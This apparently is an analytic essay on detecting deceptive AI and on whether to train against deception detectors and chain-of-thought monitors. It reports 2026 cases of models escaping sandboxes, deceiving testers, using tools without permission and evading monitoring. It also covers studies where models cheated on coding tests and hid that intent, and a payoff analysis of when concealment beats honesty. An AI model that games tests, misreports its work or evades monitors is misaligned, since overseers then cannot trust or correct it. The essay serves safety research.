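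He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, people could not check it before carrying it out. Christiano's view that checking work is much easier than producing it counts against this, at least for ordinary work. Detecting deception would also be easier than inspecting a plan, because people would need to establish only whether the AI expects the plan to hurt people, without working out all the consequences themselves. Soares credits the Alignment Research Center with working on a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows. But even a perfect solution would not catch harm that the AI had failed to foresee.

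### Whether a warning would stop anyone

A warning that doesn't show how to fix the problem can still be useful if it persuades people to stop. One DeepMind researcher surveyed in 2022 expected that conclusive proof of an AI's murderous plans would transform the debate among laboratories and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether everyone would stop after such a warning, or whether engineers would retrain the AI until it hid its thoughts better.

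The events of 2026 partly test the hopeful view, and the first evidence went against it. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

By the summer, developers were stopping anyway. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*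 says the model was not honest with testers about what it had done to reach its goals and used external tools and services without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

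These are failures of behaviour. Neither Engadget nor Rai mentions interpretability, so it's unclear whether OpenAI used it as well. The case shows that a company will give up a planned launch over evidence of deception, at least when the evidence is a record of what the model did. If a system fooled the behavioural tests, the only evidence would come from inside the model, and a company might find that easier to doubt.

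OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. According to item 14, this kind of training will produce a local patch. Finding the cause first could improve the odds of a broader fix, if the investigation finds something more specific than the bad behaviour itself.

Two days after the news about Astra, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. That fits Yudkowsky's description of one developer stopping while another carries on, although a fault in OpenAI's model is not evidence of the same fault in Google's.

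In September, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, once OpenAI had barred internet access and fixed flaws that its own AI agents found while trying to break out. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

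Government action in the United States has been limited. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and several leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves.

On November 30 Anthropic announced a delay of its own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models, which WPXI does not mention. Scripps also reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained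 AI to research future ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors did not obviously object.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leads in AI are short. WPXI reports his estimate that the American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to twelve months. In Yudkowsky's example, the careful developer had two years before a rival caught up, but by Amodei's figures a year-long repair would use up the whole lead. Amodei still considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

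## What happens when a detector is used in training

A developer that does not want to stop after a warning can try to remove the problem by *training against the detector*, which means including the detector's score as a penalty in the loss or the reward. Training then changes the model in whatever way lowers the score. In item 27 of his list, Yudkowsky predicts that this will partly improve the model's thoughts and partly hide the bad ones. In MIRI's copy of the list, he summarizes this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

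He expects this because the detector gives the same low score to a model that has stopped misbehaving and to one that still misbehaves in ways it no longer detects. The second outcome is called *concealment*. A little algebra shows when concealment is worthwhile for the model. Suppose misbehaviour, such as faking a test result, earns the model extra reward *b*. The detector catches open misbehaviour with probability *p*, and each catch reduces the model's reward by λ. If the model hides its misbehaviour, the detector catches it with a lower probability *q*, but hiding reduces the reward by *c*, perhaps because the model then works less well.

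| Behaviour | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0 |
| Open misbehaviour | *b* − λ*p* |
| Concealed misbehaviour | *b* − *c* − λ*q* |

Concealment scores higher than honesty when *b* is greater than *c* + λ*q*. For example, when *b* = 1, λ = 2 and *c* = 0.1, a detector that catches 20 percent of concealed cases leaves concealment ahead by 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. At 50 percent, concealment is behind by 0.1. The two score the same at 45 percent.

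The probability of catching open misbehaviour, *p*, does not appear in that condition. Training with a detector that catches 99 percent of open cases can still reward concealment more than honesty if the detector catches only 20 percent of hidden ones, and developers mostly have open cases to test it on. A harsher penalty helps as long as the detector catches some hidden cases. At *q* = 0.2, honesty earns more than concealment once λ exceeds 4.5, but at *q* = 0 no penalty is large enough to achieve this. With no penalty, open misbehaviour earns 1 and concealed misbehaviour 0.9, so training does not favour concealment.

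### Checking a model instead of training it

A developer can therefore keep the detector out of training, use it only to check the finished model, and discard the model if it fails the check. A detector used this way is a *held-out detector*.

As an invented example, suppose that of 100 candidate models, 70 are aligned, 28 are deceptive in a way the detector catches, and 2 are deceptive in a way it misses. If the developer discards every flagged model, 72 remain, of which 2, or about 3 percent, are deceptive. Now suppose the developer instead trains the 28 flagged models against the detector, and half become honest while half learn to hide their deception. The detector then passes all 100 models, of which 84 are honest and 16 are deceptive. Training yields 14 more honest models than discarding does, but a model that passes is over five times as likely to be deceptive. To match the rate from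 discarding, no more than about 3 percent of the flagged models could learn to hide.

Matt MacDermott drew this contrast in 2025, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts, he imagined a list of training ideas, 90 percent of which produce misaligned AIs, and an easily evaded test that 90 percent of aligned AIs pass and 90 percent of misaligned ones fail. A developer that penalises failure during training ends up with an aligned AI 10 percent of the time, the same as with no test. A developer that tries ideas from the list and discards each AI that fails gets an aligned one 50 percent of the time, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs in every 100 pass. But since only 18 in 100 pass, it would have to train five or six models on average to keep one, and few companies would willingly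 pay for that many frontier training runs.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested training against a detector in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. They first observed OpenAI's most advanced model at the time as it trained on coding tasks. It sometimes got past the tests without fixing the code, for example by making the program exit early or skip the tests. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, was very effective at spotting this when it read the chain of thought, but much less effective when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

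The researchers then added a penalty to the reward for cheating that the monitor flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the outcome in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). With a small amount of training, the penalty helped, and the model was more capable and cheated no more than one trained without the penalty. With more training, the model began to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. It still cheated fairly often, though less than the model trained without the penalty, and the monitor no longer flagged it.

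That result shows both halves of item 27. Their order also makes sense, because the payoff rule determines only which behaviour is rewarded most, and training still has to come across that behaviour. Mowshowitz points out that fooling a monitor is harder to discover than not cheating, so training produces honesty under light pressure and moves to concealment as the pressure increases. The researchers could see that the cheating continued because they had a separate way to measure it. A developer without one would have seen only that the monitor had stopped flagging cheating.

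The design may have made concealment unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who noted that the monitor used in training could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the effect of pressure on the chain of thought, and acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. Levy argued that the model had to hide only its stated intention, because the monitor did not examine the cheating itself. In the payoff rule's terms, both *q* and *c* were low. A monitor that also saw the actions might have made an honest solution the easier option.

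*Avoiding AI Deception: Lie Detectors can either Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a study by the safety research group FAR.AI, varied the quality of a lie detector that read the model's activations. The researchers used pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, and rewarded deceptive answers that the detector had not flagged, to simulate human raters who prefer a lie unless they know it is one. These details come from *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, whose author had an AI model fill in the set-ups.

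When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies and the model learned from answers it generated itself, it learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 percent of the time. Three changes led to honesty instead, with lying below 25 percent:

- a detector that caught more than about 80 percent of lies
- a strong penalty for drifting away from the original, honest model
- a training method that learns from a fixed set of existing answers

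The third change probably helps because a model that learns only from existing answers has fewer chances to find a lie the detector misses. In a second FAR.AI study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models learned to cheat on coding tasks while researchers trained them against deception probes. Some models learned to hide their deception there too, but training produced honest models when it combined a large enough penalty from the probe with a strong penalty for drifting.

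These results count against the absolute rule that some people draw from item 27, but not against the item itself, where Yudkowsky says only that part of the pressure goes towards concealment. They fit the payoff rule, in which the outcome depends on the detector and the size of the penalty. But a model that lies nearly a quarter of the time would reassure few people if the lies were about its own aims. FAR.AI's researchers also knew which answers were lies, so they could measure how many the detector caught. Nobody can yet do that for strategic deception, because of the shortage of known cases that Smith and colleagues describe, so a developer could easily think its detector was good enough to train against when it was not.

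In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict the outcome before training. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the model's final output and another that depends on its chain of thought. If the first part rewards something that the second penalises, they call the two "in conflict" and predict that people will be able to learn less from the chain of thought. Conflicting rewards had this effect in their experiments. The parts conflict in this way when training penalises thoughts about cheating but still rewards cheating. If the model has nothing to gain by hiding, even a weak detector does little harm.

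### Whether to use a model's internals in training at all

Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's final output, and never on anything they learn by looking at how it reaches its answers, because looking inside is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. He applies this to indirect pressure as well. If a monitor reveals a way of cheating and engineers fix the task that allowed it, they may be selecting for kinds of cheating the monitor cannot detect. Baker and colleagues raised the same possibility but had found no evidence of it.

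Baker and colleagues recommended against strong pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models. Yudkowsky said this was wiser than he had expected from OpenAI, and wondered whether the company would reverse its position once a competitor took the easier course. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably leave the chain of thought alone, but worried that people would see this as a cure-all, since a sufficiently smart deceptive model could still choose not to write its deception down.

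Nanda disputes the rule itself. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), he argues that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason why developers may do this with a model's outputs but not its activations, and thinks only experiments can show which is safe. Activations might also help developers specify things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew somebody was watching. He does not know whether the method would be good for frontier models and doesn't expect companies to adopt it soon.

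Nanda thinks the details matter a great deal. Training tends to find the easiest way to do well on a task. If the only way is to break the probe, the probe has to be extremely robust, but if there is also an honest way, breaking the probe only has to be harder than learning the honest way. He is also less worried about a probe that stays fixed throughout training than about one that developers retrain every hundred steps or so. After training against a fixed probe, developers could probably check the finished model by fitting a new probe to it. Repeatedly retraining the probe blocks one way of evading it after another, and may eventually leave a model that no probe can read. Unfortunately, he adds, retraining would probably also make the method work better.

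In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen argued that developers need a held-out detector, one they don't train against. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one that trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If it trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it has no held-out detector left. Schoen also expected companies to use any method that seemed useful until somebody else proved that it caused concealment. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, some of which may keep working when others break. He also said that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable check, and that he does not trust any existing lie detector. If today's detectors are unreliable, developers have less to lose by training against them, but also less reason to think that the training would make a model honest.

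Goodfire wants to use a model's internals to control what it learns from each piece of training data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on maths solutions written in pirate-speak. With ordinary training, the model learns both the maths and the pirate-speak. Goodfire breaks the training update into parts, labels them in English, and tries to keep the maths while dropping the rest. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns pirate-speak another way. The company says other methods work, as long as they do not directly oppose what the model is learning from the data.

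Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool it. To reduce hallucinations, its researchers ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model that training did not change, and used the probe's score as a reward signal. Training could then lower the score only by changing what the model wrote, because it could not alter the copy's activations. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell and that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe still detected hallucinations when run on the trained model. That is encouraging, but a model that makes up a date is usually not trying to deceive anyone, and the report comes from a company with an interest in the method.

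To keep an independent check, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to be fast because developers use them constantly, but a single test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. The company admits that this is still hypothetical, and that many of its tools share assumptions about how models store information, so a model that evaded one tool might evade others. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, and that it will examine model internals to monitor training runs.

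Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, takes a position between these. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the argument of item 27 completely right for language models. He thinks it could fail for an AI built more like a brain, because he believes brains already do something similar to interpretability-in-the-loop training. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to what the brain has learned about the world.

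In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts. It updates beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to reward. An AI built that way could be rewarded based on a detector that reads its beliefs, and the reward would change what the AI wants without directly changing those beliefs. A language model does not separate beliefs from desires, so training that discourages a thought can also change how the model represents it.

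Byrnes corrected himself in a footnote dated February 13, 2026. Suppose the AI already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the alarm. If it happens to try the one that doesn't, the reward will make it do so more often, even though the reward does not change its beliefs. Partial versions of such a plan might also earn some reward and lead the AI to the full plan step by step. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed, because the reward would not directly create a plan that the AI's beliefs did not already contain. But Soares's story in *Deep Deceptiveness* describes an AI whose ordinary skills produce a deceptive plan that goes undetected. Byrnes also concedes that the human version is unreliable, and nobody has shown that a competitive AI could keep beliefs and desires separate.

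### Pressure that nobody intended

Developers can put a detector into training without meaning to. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected about 8 percent of the episodes, or attempts at a task, in the reinforcement learning stage of training. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

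Anthropic does not know how far this changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the exposure plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. The pressure was milder and vaguer than the one Baker and colleagues applied, because seeing a chain of thought is not the same as penalising bad thoughts in it. But some of the exposed chains went to preference models, AI systems that score how good a response looks, and these may well have given higher scores to reasoning that looked nice.

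According to the report, Anthropic also tries to avoid such pressure by never training directly against its monitors or audits. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test that recreates it, try fixes on that test, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source. For Mythos Preview, they added tasks that penalise behaviour such as gaining access the model should not have. Because rewarding the model for completing the work could encourage it to misbehave more covertly, these tasks offer no such reward, which amounts to setting *b* to zero in the payoff rule.

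Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at the company. An earlier one exposed fewer than one in ten thousand of Opus 4.6's training samples, near the end of training. Redwood thinks reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the later error. With 8 percent of episodes affected, the chance that all 100 would look clean is about one in four thousand. Redwood praised Anthropic for reporting the problem and noted that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the chain of thought. It worries more about the effects of such mistakes later, when AIs do much of the development and the models are more dangerous.

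OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders, the AI models that score a model's work during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it measures how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and again before deployment.

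The practice has failed at least once. Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping training pressure off its models' chains of thought, but OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training and found that some graders had seen them. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought stayed fairly constant.

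Redwood wrote that this removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern was that the grader could have trained away mentions of rare thoughts without changing any of OpenAI's averages. For example, if a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected trajectories, the grader would have processed such a mention in only 15 of every million trajectories overall. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3 percent.

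Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought may not be enough to preserve it. Training on outputs alone can change how a model writes its reasoning, and a model trained on text from an earlier one may learn to leave out the same kinds of things. Redwood thinks either effect could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.
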